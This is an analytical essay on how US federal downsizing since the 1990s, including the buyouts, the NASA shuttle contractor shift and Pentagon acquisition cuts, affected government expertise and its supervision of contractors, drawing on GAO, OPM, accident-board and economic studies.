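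Buyouts spared agencies most of the layoffs they would otherwise have needed. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the civil service, counted 99,079 buyouts and 26,644 dismissals through reductions in force in fiscal years 1994 to 1996. Layoffs would have fallen harder on women and minorities, who on average had less seniority and were less often veterans. GAO calculated that, under some assumptions, a buyout saved over $60,000 more than a layoff across five years.

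By the end of fiscal year 1997 the government had shed almost 300,000 civilian employees outside the postal service, or 13.8 per cent of them. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (1999) reports more than 170,000 buyouts, at a cost of about $3.9 billion, or roughly $23,000 each. The payroll still grew by 9.3 per cent, mostly because of annual pay rises, but it fell by $2.4 billion after inflation.

The national total overstates the cuts at most civilian agencies, at least at first. Between September 1992 and March 1995, the Defense Department lost about 114,000 civilian employees, while the rest of the government lost about 45,000, less than 4 per cent of its staff. The Defense Department was closing bases after the Cold War and had less work to do.

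Despite the many retirements, GAO found that the average employee's length of service rose by 1.6 years over the five years. It would probably have fallen if agencies had kept hiring at a normal rate, but many had frozen hiring. The federal workforce of 1997 was older and on average more experienced than that of 1992, but it had fewer junior employees who could eventually replace the senior ones. GAO warned of trouble if experienced workers then began to retire in greater numbers. In the invented example in the first section, the missing recruits did more damage than the buyout, and the damage came years later.

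### Why the agencies missed the target

The agencies reduced the number of jobs as Congress had asked, but they made little progress in cutting the kinds of job that Gore's task force had targeted.

| Control jobs | Goal for 1999 | Defence agencies, 1992 to March 1995 | Other agencies, 1992 to March 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors to other staff | 1:15 | 1:6.9 to 1:7.4 | 1:7 to 1:7.6 |
| Personnel | −50% | −8.3% | −7.0% |
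| Budget | −50% | −1.8% | +0.1% |
| Accounting and auditing | −50% | −4.1% | −1.0% |
| Acquisition | −50% | −12.2% | −2.4% |
| Headquarters staff | −50% | −1.8% | −6.5% |

Gore's staff objected that this period began before they made their recommendations and ended too soon to show recent progress. The objection was fair, but the later figures were not much better. By the end of fiscal year 1997, the government as a whole had 7.7 employees per supervisor.

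The ratio moved so slowly partly because the workforce was shrinking too. The number of supervisors in defence agencies fell by 17 per cent, from about 122,000 to about 101,000, while their whole workforce fell by 12 per cent. To reach one supervisor for every 15 employees without changing the size of the workforce again, they would have had to cut the number of supervisors to about 53,000.

GAO found that agencies had mostly used buyouts to meet the numerical ceilings. Neither the Act nor the White House budget office required them to aim buyouts at control jobs, and many set easier goals. Only one of the 15 agencies whose plans GAO read had adopted the 1:15 ratio. The Agriculture Department said its firefighting crews needed to be smaller than that for safety. The housing department planned to hire 23 per cent more acquisition specialists, because reviewers had criticised its weaknesses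 in that area for years.

Buyouts are also a poor way to remove particular people, since nobody has to accept one. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to give up to 80 per cent of its buyouts to managers and supervisors, but they took about 20 per cent.

Other agencies met the goal on paper by reclassifying supervisors. GAO found that 19 of the 24 agencies it surveyed had turned some supervisors into team leaders or ordinary staff. At Marshall, these changes accounted for 41 per cent of the reduction in supervisors. Reclassification also complicates a statistic that favours the cuts, OPM's calculation that supervisors held 13 per cent of jobs in 1994 but accounted for 35 per cent of the permanent positions eliminated over the next two years. Many of the supervisors whose positions were eliminated stayed on, and GAO later found that most former supervisors had kept the same grade and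 pay.

By March 1995, agencies outside the Defense Department had cut their acquisition staff by 2.4 per cent, far short of the target of half. Missing the target may well have helped them supervise contractors, since halving the staff would have left far fewer people to question contractors' claims.

### What the agencies reported

GAO surveyed 24 agencies and parts of agencies within the seven departments and agencies that it expected to pay nearly 85 per cent of all buyouts. They included the Federal Aviation Administration, the Geological Survey, several large Army and Navy commands and two NASA centres. Together they employed about 31 per cent of the executive branch's civilians, and between fiscal years 1993 and 1995 they lost nearly 85,000 full-time posts, or 12 per cent. All 24 replied, usually through personnel officials, and GAO did not verify their answers.

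| Harm from downsizing | Agencies reporting it, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Lost corporate memory and expertise | 15 |
| Backlogs after key people left | 11 |
| Lower morale | 8 |
| Projects delayed or cancelled | 5 |
| Lower productivity | 4 |
| Weaker oversight of contractors | 2 |

Half the agencies thought downsizing had somewhat or greatly hindered their missions. Ten could not say, one saw no effect, and one thought it had helped.

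Personnel officials know who has left and how long each person had worked there, but they are less likely to know whether the remaining engineers are making worse judgements. Their answers are therefore decent evidence that experienced people left, and weaker evidence about the effects. Only two agencies reported weaker oversight of contractors, the item closest to supervisory competence, even though the group included NASA centres and military commands that depended heavily on contractors. Perhaps oversight mostly held up, or perhaps personnel officials were poorly placed to see the damage. The survey results are consistent with either explanation, but the figure of 15 should be cited together with the figure for contractor oversight.

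In the written comments, one agency said its inspector general, its internal watchdog, had lost mainly experienced auditors and investigators, and it expected their colleagues to need considerable time to reach the same level. Another agency thought it would take three years to regain its previous skill in managing fires. A third had paid a buyout to its only engineer in one region, then had to hire that person back as a contractor.

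At NASA's Lewis Research Center, 18 of the 199 people who took buyouts in fiscal year 1994 came back as employees of contractors, five of them within a week. NASA could still use their knowledge, but only through private companies, after the government had paid each of them up to $25,000 to leave. GAO found no sign that this was common.

Agencies that planned their buyouts reported better results. The Naval Supply Systems Command, for example, restricted buyouts by occupation and grade so that it could shed surplus skills and keep critical ones. But the agencies were judging their own planning, and a well-run agency might have coped better even without a plan. Some evidence from later rounds suggests that planning helped. Congress had begun to require a plan before an agency could offer buyouts, and GAO found that most of the six agencies it examined from that period had used buyouts more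 effectively than agencies had in the early rounds.

### Evidence that performance held up

OPM published its own study in 1998. It surveyed 75 personnel offices, of which 71 replied, and visited 21 sites. It also had the offices hand out 1,170 questionnaires to managers and staff, and 551 (47 per cent) came back. Because fewer than half responded, those who did may have been unusually angry or loyal.

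OPM concluded that most sites had made cuts across the board, with little or no regard for the long-term effect on their ability to do the work. Gore's task force had criticised earlier governments for cutting this way. Only 22 per cent of respondents thought their site had properly considered how the work would get done, and 10 per cent of employees thought the result was a more productive organisation. Personnel offices were more positive, with 80 per cent believing that their site had taken adequate steps to define its core mission and the skills it needed.

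OPM's tables of who remained are more favourable to the cuts than its survey.

| Permanent staff | 1994 | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 421,745 | 403,277 | −4.4% |
| Administrative | 508,277 | 504,113 | −0.8% |
| Technical | 348,197 | 328,831 | −5.6% |
| Clerical | 234,469 | 192,557 | −17.9% |
| Blue collar | 279,331 | 242,156 | −13.3% |

Clerical and manual jobs took the heaviest cuts, and computers were removing clerical work in private companies too. The number of staff in the upper grades, GS-12 to GS-15, rose slightly. Judged only by the number of professionals employed, the downsizing had done limited harm to expertise by 1996. But the table does not separate veterans from professionals who had just taken over a veteran's job. The blue-collar cuts also presumably removed some craft skills like those Marshall lost with its workshops.

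GAO's *Federal Downsizing* (1998) provides the best case for the cuts. GAO picked one heavily reduced component in each of five agencies and interviewed officials, union representatives, employees and a few customers. The components shrank by 16 to 61 per cent between fiscal years 1993 and 1996. Officials at all five generally believed that they had maintained performance, and credited narrower missions, simpler procedures and retraining. One official at the Public Buildings Service, which runs federal office buildings, said downsizing had been healthy because it forced changes through faster.

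Some figures support them. Tenants' satisfaction with the Public Buildings Service rose from 74 to 77 per cent, although the service surveyed different buildings in different years. The housing department's Office of Housing combined the single-family mortgage work of 17 field offices in one centre and reported shorter processing times. OPM turned its background investigations unit into a company owned by former employees, which completed about 20 per cent more investigations in fiscal year 1997 than the unit had the year before. This increase does not measure how carefully the investigations were done.

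GAO warned that few of the components had measured their performance before the cuts, so there was little to compare with. Most of the contrary evidence came from people outside management. Three of the five Office of Housing customers GAO interviewed were dissatisfied or had mixed feelings, and all three blamed the loss of staff with technical knowledge, which one called a "brain drain". The department's inspector general also reported a serious loss of technical expertise. At the Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water projects in the western states, five of seven customers were dissatisfied, but none blamed downsizing.

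Even inside the components, people were more confident about the present than the future. Officials at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, for instance, thought they still had the staff they needed but worried about what further cuts would do. The Public Buildings Service admitted that it had badly overestimated its rental income for three years, and its officials thought inexperienced staff were part of the reason.

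Most agencies seem to have got through the first few years without obvious failure, though nobody appears to have measured the quality of their technical judgement. In *A Study of the Long-Term Effects of Federal Workforce Reduction* (2013), the Coalition for Effective Change blamed the downsizing for backlogs, weaker oversight and a boom in contracting. The coalition represents federal employees and managers and was arguing against new cuts. It did not try to separate the effects of the downsizing from everything else that changed over those twenty years.

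### Measuring the loss of one official

An agency that downsizes usually changes its budget, workload and procedures at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the departures by comparing the agency before and after. Economists have addressed this problem by studying government purchasing, where there are records of millions of contracts and people sometimes leave for reasons unrelated to the work.

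Warren (2014), in *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms*, used retirements. A contracting officer is the official who draws up and manages the government's side of a contract, and when one retires the others must absorb the work. An invented example shows the logic. An office has ten officers and 500 contracts a year, or 50 each. Two officers retire, and the rest now handle 62.5 each. If the share of contracts that need renegotiating then rises from 20 to 25 per cent, the estimated effect is

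5 percentage points / 12.5 contracts = 0.4 percentage points for each extra contract per officer.

Warren does this statistically for 85 civilian procurement offices and 150,000 contracts over 11 years. The method works only if the timing of retirements is unrelated to how difficult the contracts are. This is plausible, since age and pension rules largely determine when people retire.

When workload rose, offices relied less on competitive bidding and on firm fixed-price contracts, under which the supplier bears the cost of overruns. They also renegotiated more often and paid more. Warren attributes this to the time it takes to write a careful contract. A busy officer leaves more possibilities uncovered, and each may lead to a renegotiation later. A vaguer contract is also harder for companies to compete over. The officer also expects changes and so chooses terms that are easier to alter,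 such as paying the supplier's costs plus a fee, which gives the supplier little reason to economise.

An earlier version, *Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms* (Warren and Huff, 2012), also covers the military. Across 4.6 million Defense Department contracts, it again found less competition, more renegotiation and higher costs in busier offices. However, busy defence officers used more fixed-price contracts, while busy civilian officers used fewer. The evidence that overwork does harm therefore looks solid, but the reason for the harm is less certain.

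Contracting officers' workloads rose sharply between fiscal years 2000 and 2010. Federal spending on contracts grew from just over $200 billion to over $500 billion, while the number of contracting officers grew from 26,588 to 35,707. Average contract spending per officer rose from about $7.5 million to about $14 million, not adjusted for inflation. The downsizing of the 1990s had left fewer officers to handle the work, but most of the increase in workload came from higher spending.

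When an employee retires, an office loses both that person's labor and their knowledge. Warren attributes the whole effect to workload, but some of it could be due to lost expertise, and the method can't separate the two.

In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida, Iossa and colleagues (2020) tried to measure competence itself. They scored federal offices using employees' answers to the government's staff survey and matched the scores with records of service and construction contracts. Simply comparing offices would mislead, because good offices may get the hardest projects. The economists therefore looked at how contracts fared when an office's competence fell because certain kinds of employee had died, since nobody chooses the timing of a death.

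More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. If every office had matched NASA, which was in the top tenth, delays across the sample would have fallen by 4.8 million days and overruns by $6.7 billion. Cooperation within an office seemed to matter most, which fits the view that much of an agency's skill belongs to a group. This evidence is weaker because a death also brings grief and extra work, either of which could delay a contract without making anyone less competent.

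Several of the same economists applied the method to military research in *Buyers' Role in Innovation Procurement* (2021). They found that a 1 per cent increase in the share of relevant officials who died reduced the number of patents per contract by 32.3 per cent. Citations to those patents, a rough sign of their importance, fell by 20.5 per cent. The result came from deaths in the six months before a contract was awarded, so the officials contributed mainly by deciding what to ask for and whom to choose, and less by watching the work afterwards.

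This figure seems too large to take literally. If it means one more death per hundred officials, a linear extrapolation implies that a little over three more deaths per hundred would eliminate every patent. The direction of the effect is believable, but scaling up the figure is not a reliable way to predict the effect of a buyout.

A newer study suggests that it matters a great deal which officials leave. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) examined 16 million public purchases in Russia and traced 39 per cent of the variation in prices for closely matched items to the individual officials and organisations that did the buying. Whether a departure raises or lowers what the government pays therefore depends on how good the departing buyer was.

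### From purchasing to safety

These studies are better evidence of cause and effect than the GAO and OPM surveys, but they concern contracting, which is a different job from supervising technology. A contracting office handles many contracts, and its mistakes show up within a few years as delays and higher bills, whereas a safety reviewer may work for a decade without encountering a serious design flaw. There are too few reactor accidents or lost spacecraft to repeat Warren's calculation on them. The studies also provide little evidence on whether an official can tell that a company's technical claim is false. Writing a complete contract is a related skill, since both depend on knowing what could go wrong, but someone could be good at one and poor at the other.

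These studies also measure small losses. When one officer retires, colleagues can cover the work and may remember why the office does things as it does. If a fifth of the office leaves together, there may be nobody left to ask, and the damage per person could be much greater. It could also be smaller, because an agency that expects to lose many people can drop tasks, merge offices or arrange handovers, as some did in the 1990s. An agency can't prepare this way for an unexpected death. People also choose whether to take a buyout, and those who do may be better or worse than average at their jobs.

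The studies support the claim that losing officials can measurably harm the government's dealings with companies, even when the office keeps its files and rules. They don't provide an estimate that applies to inspectors or to a mass departure.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration cut the workforce much faster. Brookings' *Is government too big* contrasts its effort with Gore's review, which began inside the government and addressed performance as well as cost. President Trump first had Elon Musk lead an outside organisation, known as DOGE, that was to develop ideas for the White House budget office. An executive order of 20 January 2025 then brought DOGE into the government by renaming an existing technology office.

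The main tool was again paying employees to leave. Under the deferred resignation programme, employees who agreed to resign kept their salaries for several months, mostly without having to work. About 154,000 people had accepted by the summer of 2025, whereas agencies in the 1990s took five years to pay 170,000 buyouts.

In November 2025 OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that about 317,000 employees had left the government that year and 68,000 had joined. That is a net loss of roughly 250,000 from a workforce of about 2.4 million, or around 10 per cent. It is also about four times the average annual loss of about 60,000 in the 1990s, though the two figures were calculated slightly differently. By early 2026 the Labor Department's count of federal jobs, which includes the postal service, had fallen by about 330,000, or 11 per cent, from its October 2024 peak.

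In the 1990s agencies lost a generation of new staff mostly by not hiring them. In 2025 the administration also restricted hiring, limiting most agencies to one new hire for every four people who left. But in February of that year agencies also dismissed about 25,000 employees who were still on probation, which usually covers the first year or two in a job. The agencies had only just begun to train these people. Court orders brought many of them back for a time.

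## Supervising contractors with fewer engineers: the space shuttle and the Pentagon since 1990

The surveys of the 1990s could not show whether agencies had become worse at judging what contractors told them. There is better evidence from NASA's shuttle programme and the Defense Department, because some of their projects later failed and investigators worked out who had checked what. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew in 2003. The Defense Department, which monitors the companies that build its weapons and satellites, spent billions on spy satellites that never flew. During the 1990s the shuttle programme and the Pentagon's buying organisations each cut their own staff by about half.

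### The case for a single contractor

After the Challenger accident NASA added safety staff and inspections, and by 1991 some felt that it had overreacted. The shuttle budget also lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in the decade before 2003, partly because the International Space Station kept running over budget and the White House made NASA cover the overruns from its human spaceflight funds. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, wanted to free engineers from the shuttle so they could finish the station and start planning a human mission to Mars.

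In November 1994 Goldin asked Christopher Kraft, a former director of the Johnson Space Center, to look for savings. Kraft and five other former NASA officials and aerospace executives set out their proposals in NASA's *Report of the Space Shuttle Management Independent Review Team* (1995), usually called the Kraft report.

Kraft's team thought the shuttle's management had not matured along with the vehicle. The shuttle had flown successfully more than 65 times and was, in their view, "about as safe as today's technology will provide". Yet technicians replaced about 150 pieces of hardware on an orbiter between flights, although an average flight had only ten anomalies, most of them trivial. As many as 4,000 people worked on safety, reliability and quality assurance, at a cost of more than $350 million. The team believed that managers used this "safety shield" to avoid making decisions, and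 that so many layers of checking might make the shuttle less safe because no individual felt responsible.

Kraft's team also sensibly criticized the contractors' incentives. NASA was managing 86 shuttle contracts with 56 firms. A firm that cut its costs earned a one-time bonus, but it also shrank the contract on which NASA would calculate its future fees. The team proposed handing daily operations to one prime contractor, which would keep a share of any lasting savings. NASA would set the requirements and otherwise not intervene.

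Kraft's team did worry about expertise, complaining that NASA was turning into "a contract management agency". They quoted a NASA scientist who said that people used to come to NASA for information and now came for a contract. Veterans of Marshall had made the same complaint about the 1970s, but they wanted the government to do more of the work itself, while Kraft's team wanted NASA to give up routine operations so that its engineers could go back to developing new technology. Goldin started one in-house project, the X-38 crew rescue vehicle, partly to give young engineers hands-on experience, but in 2001 the White House proposed cancelling it to save money.

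NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, objected within months. They wrote that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, where NASA prepared shuttles for launch, wrote to President Clinton in August 1995. He explained that government and contractor engineering teams checked each other's work. He admitted that this double check was expensive, but he considered removing it the biggest threat to crews since Challenger.

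### From oversight to insight

NASA went ahead and signed an operations contract in October 1996 with United Space Alliance, a company that Lockheed Martin and Rockwell owned jointly. The company took over orbiter preparation, astronaut training and many of the inspections that NASA staff had done. It could keep 35 per cent of any savings if it met safety conditions.

People at NASA described the accompanying change as a move from "oversight" to "insight". Under oversight, a government inspector might check a repaired wire and sign for it before technicians close the panel. Under insight, the contractor's own inspector signs, and the government reviews the contractor's records, audits a sample of the work and watches for trends. Insight takes far fewer people, and a good analyst may find patterns that an inspector at one panel would miss. But the analyst depends on what the contractor chose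 to record. An analyst who rarely handles the hardware also has fewer chances to develop the tacit expertise to notice that a record is wrong.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) includes yearly counts of everyone who worked on the shuttle.

| Year | NASA civil servants | Contractor staff | Contractor staff per civil servant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 3,781 | 26,310 | 7.0 |
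| 1995 | 2,959 | 22,387 | 7.6 |
| 1997 | 2,195 | 17,281 | 7.9 |
| 1999 | 1,777 | 16,291 | 9.2 |
| 2002 | 1,718 | 15,744 | 9.2 |

Between 1993 and 2002, NASA's shuttle staff fell by 55 per cent and its contractors' by 40 per cent. The number of civil servants working on the programme at headquarters fell from 120 to 12. The director of Kennedy Space Center threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts to his safety staff. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme from headquarters, resigned after NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, moved its management back to Houston, where it had been before the Challenger accident.

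The Kraft report does not account for all of this. NASA had already shed more than 800 shuttle civil servants between 1993 and 1995, and a 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that the early cuts came mostly from consolidation and had little effect on the programme. The workload also shrank, from eight flights in fiscal year 1997 to four in each of the next two years. By one estimate the contract saved more than $1 billion in its first six years, although in 1996 its supporters had expected it to save $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s.

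### Warnings before the accident

In July 1999 Columbia had two serious failures on one flight. A damaged wire caused a short circuit, and a metal pin shot out of an engine injector and ruptured the nozzle. Goldin asked a team under Henry McDonald, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, to examine the whole fleet.

In NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000), McDonald's team praised the workforce and acknowledged that NASA had moved to a smaller, contractor-run programme with large savings and no major incident. But the team thought NASA was eroding the safety processes that had made this possible. Some technical areas were "one-deep", covered by a single person. When NASA inspected the fleet's wiring after the short circuit, it had so few specialists that quality assurance staff with no wiring experience carried out critical inspections.

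McDonald's team also criticised NASA for removing many of the points at which a government inspector had to check the work. NASA had mostly done this where another inspection or a test covered the same item, but the team thought that losing the backup left more places where one person's mistake could go uncaught. Engine pins had come out 19 times before without rupturing the nozzle, and the team believed this had led NASA to accept the risk. The team wanted NASA to hire more people of its own instead of relying on contractors' staff.

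GAO's *Space Shuttle* (2000) followed in August. By then NASA itself recognised that it no longer had enough people to oversee the contractor adequately. The part of the agency that included the shuttle had more than twice as many workers over 60 as under 30. Training a new engineer could take two years or more, and experienced staff had little time to teach. Much like the imaginary agency in the first section, NASA had too few people in the cohorts that should have been qualifying.

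NASA had stopped the downsizing in December 1999. It planned to add 95 people to the shuttle program in fiscal year 2000 and asked for another 278 the year after. In 2001, GAO's *Space Shuttle Safety* noted that many of the additional staff were new hires who would need considerable training, and that NASA still had vacancies in some areas critical to safety. The Board counted slightly fewer shuttle civil servants in 2002 than in 1999, so departures must have offset most of the hiring.

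### The foam strike

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members.

Specialists reviewing the launch film found the debris strike on the second day of the flight. It was larger than any they had seen, and their chairman asked for pictures of the wing from the Defense Department's cameras. Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance formed a team to estimate the damage. A Boeing analyst used Crater, a mathematical model fitted to tests with much smaller debris, and it predicted gouges deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this result, reasoning that Crater usually overestimated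 damage and did not account for a denser layer at the base of each tile.

The team used a similar formula for the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon. It predicted that debris striking at an angle of more than 15 degrees would go through the outer coating. The engineers thought that foam, being light, would not go through at angles below 21 degrees. They reached both conclusions mostly by judgement, without tests of foam that size.

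The analysts were not well placed to make that judgement. Boeing had recently moved responsibility for Crater from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and this was the first flight the Houston analysts had handled alone. Interviews after the accident suggested that their training had been good, but the Board found that they did not yet understand the model as well as the senior analysts in California. They also did not fully use those analysts' experience, partly because of contractual arrangements. Boeing had handed over the tool without passing on all the tacit expertise needed to interpret its results. Because that loss took place inside a contractor, it does not appear in NASA's own headcount.

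NASA should have been able to catch the mistake, but its managers barely discussed the assumptions when the team presented its conclusion on 24 January. The engineers knew the foam could have hit the leading edge, but their briefings did not cover damage there. None of the managers asked about it or consulted the analysts in California.

People lower in the hierarchy made three separate requests for pictures of the wing. Managers asked who had made the requests and whether anyone had a "mandatory requirement", and nobody took the pictures. Foam had struck orbiters on many earlier flights without disaster, and a tile expert whom the managers trusted told them that this strike would only require extra maintenance. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, much as Thiokol's engineers had before Challenger's launch. Safety staff attended the meetings but did not challenge anything.

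The pictures might have helped save the crew. NASA later worked out that if managers had established by the seventh day that the damage was potentially catastrophic, they might have launched the shuttle Atlantis in time for a rescue, though only with flawless preparation.

### How much the cuts explain

The Board wrote that NASA's organisational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The organisational causes it listed include the compromises NASA made in the 1970s to get the shuttle approved, years of tight budgets, shifting priorities, schedule pressure, the mistaken idea that the shuttle was operational, and the lack of an agreed national vision for spaceflight. The Board did not rank or quantify these causes. It treated the staff cuts as one result of the search for savings.

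NASA was under schedule pressure by 2003. It had promised that by a set date it would launch a connecting module to complete the basic version of the space station, and during the flight managers looked into how the foam strike might affect the launch schedule. This pressure could explain their lack of curiosity even if NASA had enough engineers.

Warwick, reporting on the findings for FlightGlobal, quoted Board member John Logsdon as saying that treating the shuttle as mature had led NASA to back off its safety oversight, and "that was a mistake". Another member, Stephen Turcotte, argued that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". The Board wanted an engineering authority outside the shuttle programme to control technical requirements and any waivers.

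The retreat from oversight seems a more convincing cause than the loss of staff. A larger engineering staff might have included someone who could say with authority that Crater did not apply, but the engineers NASA still had were already asking for the right evidence and could not get managers to obtain it. The agency lacked a technically strong group with the duty to repeat a contractor's analysis and the standing to insist on an answer. Later in 2003 it created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center to do tests and analysis independently of its programmes.

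### Halving the Pentagon's buyers

Congress disliked the size of the Pentagon's acquisition bureaucracy even more than Gore's task force had, and singled it out in a series of laws starting in 1996. It ordered a cut of 25,000 posts in each of fiscal years 1998 and 1999, though the defence secretary could make the cuts smaller. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *DoD Acquisition Workforce Reduction Trends and Impacts* (2000), the acquisition workforce fell from 460,516 people at the end of fiscal year 1990 to 230,556 at the end of fiscal year 1999.

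Over the same period the number of purchases a year rose by about 12 per cent, from 13.2 million to 14.8 million, while their value fell by 3 per cent. Most of these purchases were small and needed little supervision, and by the end of the decade staff were making many of them with government credit cards. Contract actions above $100,000, which the auditors thought made the most work, rose by 28 per cent, from 97,948 to 125,692.

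Halving the workforce did not mean halving the number of experts, because the total covered nearly everyone employed by organisations whose main business was acquisition, including typists and warehouse staff. The total also reflected reorganisations, such as when the Army merged a command of 38,000 people into another.

| Group | 1990 | 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and architects | 69,535 | 46,042 | −34% |
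| Quality assurance and inspection | 12,117 | 5,191 | −57% |
| Administrative and clerical | 85,470 | 44,967 | −47% |
| Blue collar | 87,286 | 26,970 | −69% |
| Military personnel | 77,609 | 39,628 | −49% |
| Whole acquisition workforce | 460,516 | 230,556 | −50% |

The Pentagon cut the staff who check contractors' work and costs more heavily than the staff who place the orders. The number of contracting officers fell by only 13 per cent between 1994 and 1999. The number of quality assurance staff fell much more sharply than the number of engineers, and the separate agency that audits contractors' costs shrank by 44 per cent over the decade.

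The auditors interviewed senior staff at 14 of the 21 main acquisition organisations.

| Effect of the cuts | Organisations reporting it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Too few staff to manage requirements | 9 |
| Some skill imbalances | 9 |
| Higher costs from buying in technical support | 7 |
| Difficulty keeping staff | 6 |
| Less scrutiny and slower reviews | 4 |
| Backlogs in closing completed contracts | 3 |

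The auditors did not verify these answers, which came from people with an interest in avoiding further cuts, but some details are still informative. One organisation estimated that hiring engineering support from companies cost an extra $20,000 to $180,000 per person per year. Another said some of its contractors had told it that they stopped inspecting every product when it did. If so, government inspections had been prompting these contractors to do their own, and the cut removed both checks.

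A separate audit, still unpublished at the time, gave more direct evidence. One technical monitor had to oversee 43 contracts worth about $621 million. On another contract, the responsible officials could not show that they were qualified to judge whether the hours and mix of labour they had approved were reasonable.

Reforms offset part of the loss. Ten of the 14 organisations said credit cards had made small purchases more efficient, and one had cut the time these took from 11 months to about six weeks. Another replaced strict product inspection with statistical analysis and lowered its surcharge to users from 28.7 to 19.8 per cent. The auditors accepted that the reforms helped but concluded that staff numbers had fallen faster than productivity had risen. They also cited a forecast that 55,000 experienced civilians, about 43 per cent of the core acquisition staff, would leave by 2005.

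### The Young panel

Only four of the 14 organisations mentioned weaker scrutiny. In 2003 a panel looked more closely at purchases of military and intelligence satellites, which are especially difficult to scrutinise. Its chairman, Thomas Young, had directed a NASA centre and later been president of the aerospace company Martin Marietta.

The Young panel concluded that the government's ability to lead and manage space programmes had seriously eroded. It blamed a 1990s policy called "total system performance responsibility", under which a contractor took charge of the whole design and the government gave up much of its power to direct the work. The policy resembled NASA's move from oversight to insight and, like it, appealed to an agency that was losing staff. The panel described SBIRS High, a missile-warning satellite programme managed under the policy, as a case study in how not to run a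 space programme.

The panel's other findings had less to do with staff. Managers had begun to put cost ahead of mission success, and the whole system was biased towards unrealistically low estimates, because officials needed a low figure to get a programme approved and companies needed one to win the contract. Incumbents had lost more than 90% of recent competitions. The panel thought this was because newcomers had no record of what such a satellite had really cost, and so could be more optimistic.

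Some invented numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose the incumbent knows that a satellite will cost $10 billion, and bids that. A newcomer makes an honest estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere from $6 billion to $14 billion. If the lower bid always wins, the newcomer wins only when its estimate is below $10 billion, and its average winning bid is

(6 + 10) / 2 = $8 billion.

The newcomer's bid is 20 per cent too low, although nobody has lied and its estimates are right on average. A government engineer who has worked on similar satellites can spot the problem and reject the bid, but an official who only compares the bids will probably set the budget at $8 billion.

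### Future Imagery Architecture

This is roughly what happened to Future Imagery Architecture, a late-1990s plan for a new generation of spy satellites, some with optical cameras and some with radar. The buyer was the National Reconnaissance Office, a secretive part of the Defense Department that takes much of its staff from the Air Force and the CIA. The inspector general's totals do not measure its losses directly. Most of the programme remains classified, and the fullest public account is Philip Taubman's November 2007 article in the New York Times.

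The trouble started before any company bid. Congress and the office set strict spending limits, and in 1998 the office invited proposals even though an internal assessment had questioned whether it could get such advanced satellites on that budget and schedule. Lockheed Martin had built the country's optical spy satellites for decades. Boeing had never built one, but it offered an innovative design and said it could stay within the limits. The office accepted Boeing's projections and gave it the contract in September 1999.

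The government then left Boeing largely to monitor its own work, in line with the policy the Young panel later criticised. According to Taubman, budget cuts and the departure of experienced staff had deprived the office of the expertise to make sound engineering evaluations of its own. Boeing also stood to lose money under the contract if it reported overruns, which discouraged candour. Its programme manager later admitted that it had been in his interest to be optimistic.

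The technical problems included electronic parts containing a kind of tin that can grow tiny whiskers in space and cause short circuits. The Young panel judged the programme underfunded, technically flawed and impossible to carry out as it stood. The government added money and time, but cancelled the optical satellites in 2005 after losing at least $4 billion on them. Boeing kept the radar part of the programme, and those satellites eventually flew.

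Underfunding explains much of this, even without any loss of expertise. The spending limits existed before Boeing bid, and even excellent supervisors could not have made the satellites cheaper. The users also asked for a lot, and the Young panel complained that the government let requirements for space programmes grow without control. Changing a satellite's requirements partway through development can push it far over budget even if the original bid was honest.

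Still, underfunding and weak supervision are hard to separate. A government usually finds out that a budget is unrealistic when its own experts make an independent estimate and someone senior believes them. In 1998 the government's experts did make such an estimate, as the internal assessment shows, but the office went ahead anyway. The loss of staff is therefore a weak explanation for the decision to accept the bid, but a better one for why the government took so long afterwards to find out how badly the work was going.

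### Rebuilding the acquisition workforce

The Pentagon decided that it had cut too far. In 2008 Congress created a fund for hiring and training acquisition staff, and in 2009 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, announced plans to add 20,000 posts, more than half by turning contractors' jobs into government ones. The workforce grew from about 126,000 in 2008 to about 153,000 in early 2015. These counts use a narrower definition of the workforce than the earlier figure of 460,516. Using a similarly narrow definition, the inspector general had counted 146,071 in 1998.

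Most of the growth therefore only brought the Pentagon back to its 1998 level, and the new staff were on average less experienced than those who had left. Government auditors also found that the Pentagon had missed its growth targets in some priority fields, including contracting and engineering. In 2025 it began to shrink its civilian workforce again, with an initial target of 5 to 8 per cent.

### NASA since the shuttle

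NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 and began buying flights to the space station from companies at fixed prices, with lighter supervision than before. The results are the best argument for insight. SpaceX, at first the less experienced of NASA's two suppliers, has carried astronauts regularly since 2020, and few people think more government inspectors would have improved its record.

A software error kept the other supplier's capsule, Boeing's Starliner, from reaching the station on its first uncrewed test flight in December 2019. NASA had worked with Boeing for decades and trusted it. NASA's Steve Stich said afterwards that the agency had perhaps concentrated on SpaceX because its methods were unfamiliar, and had put too few people alongside Boeing's software team.

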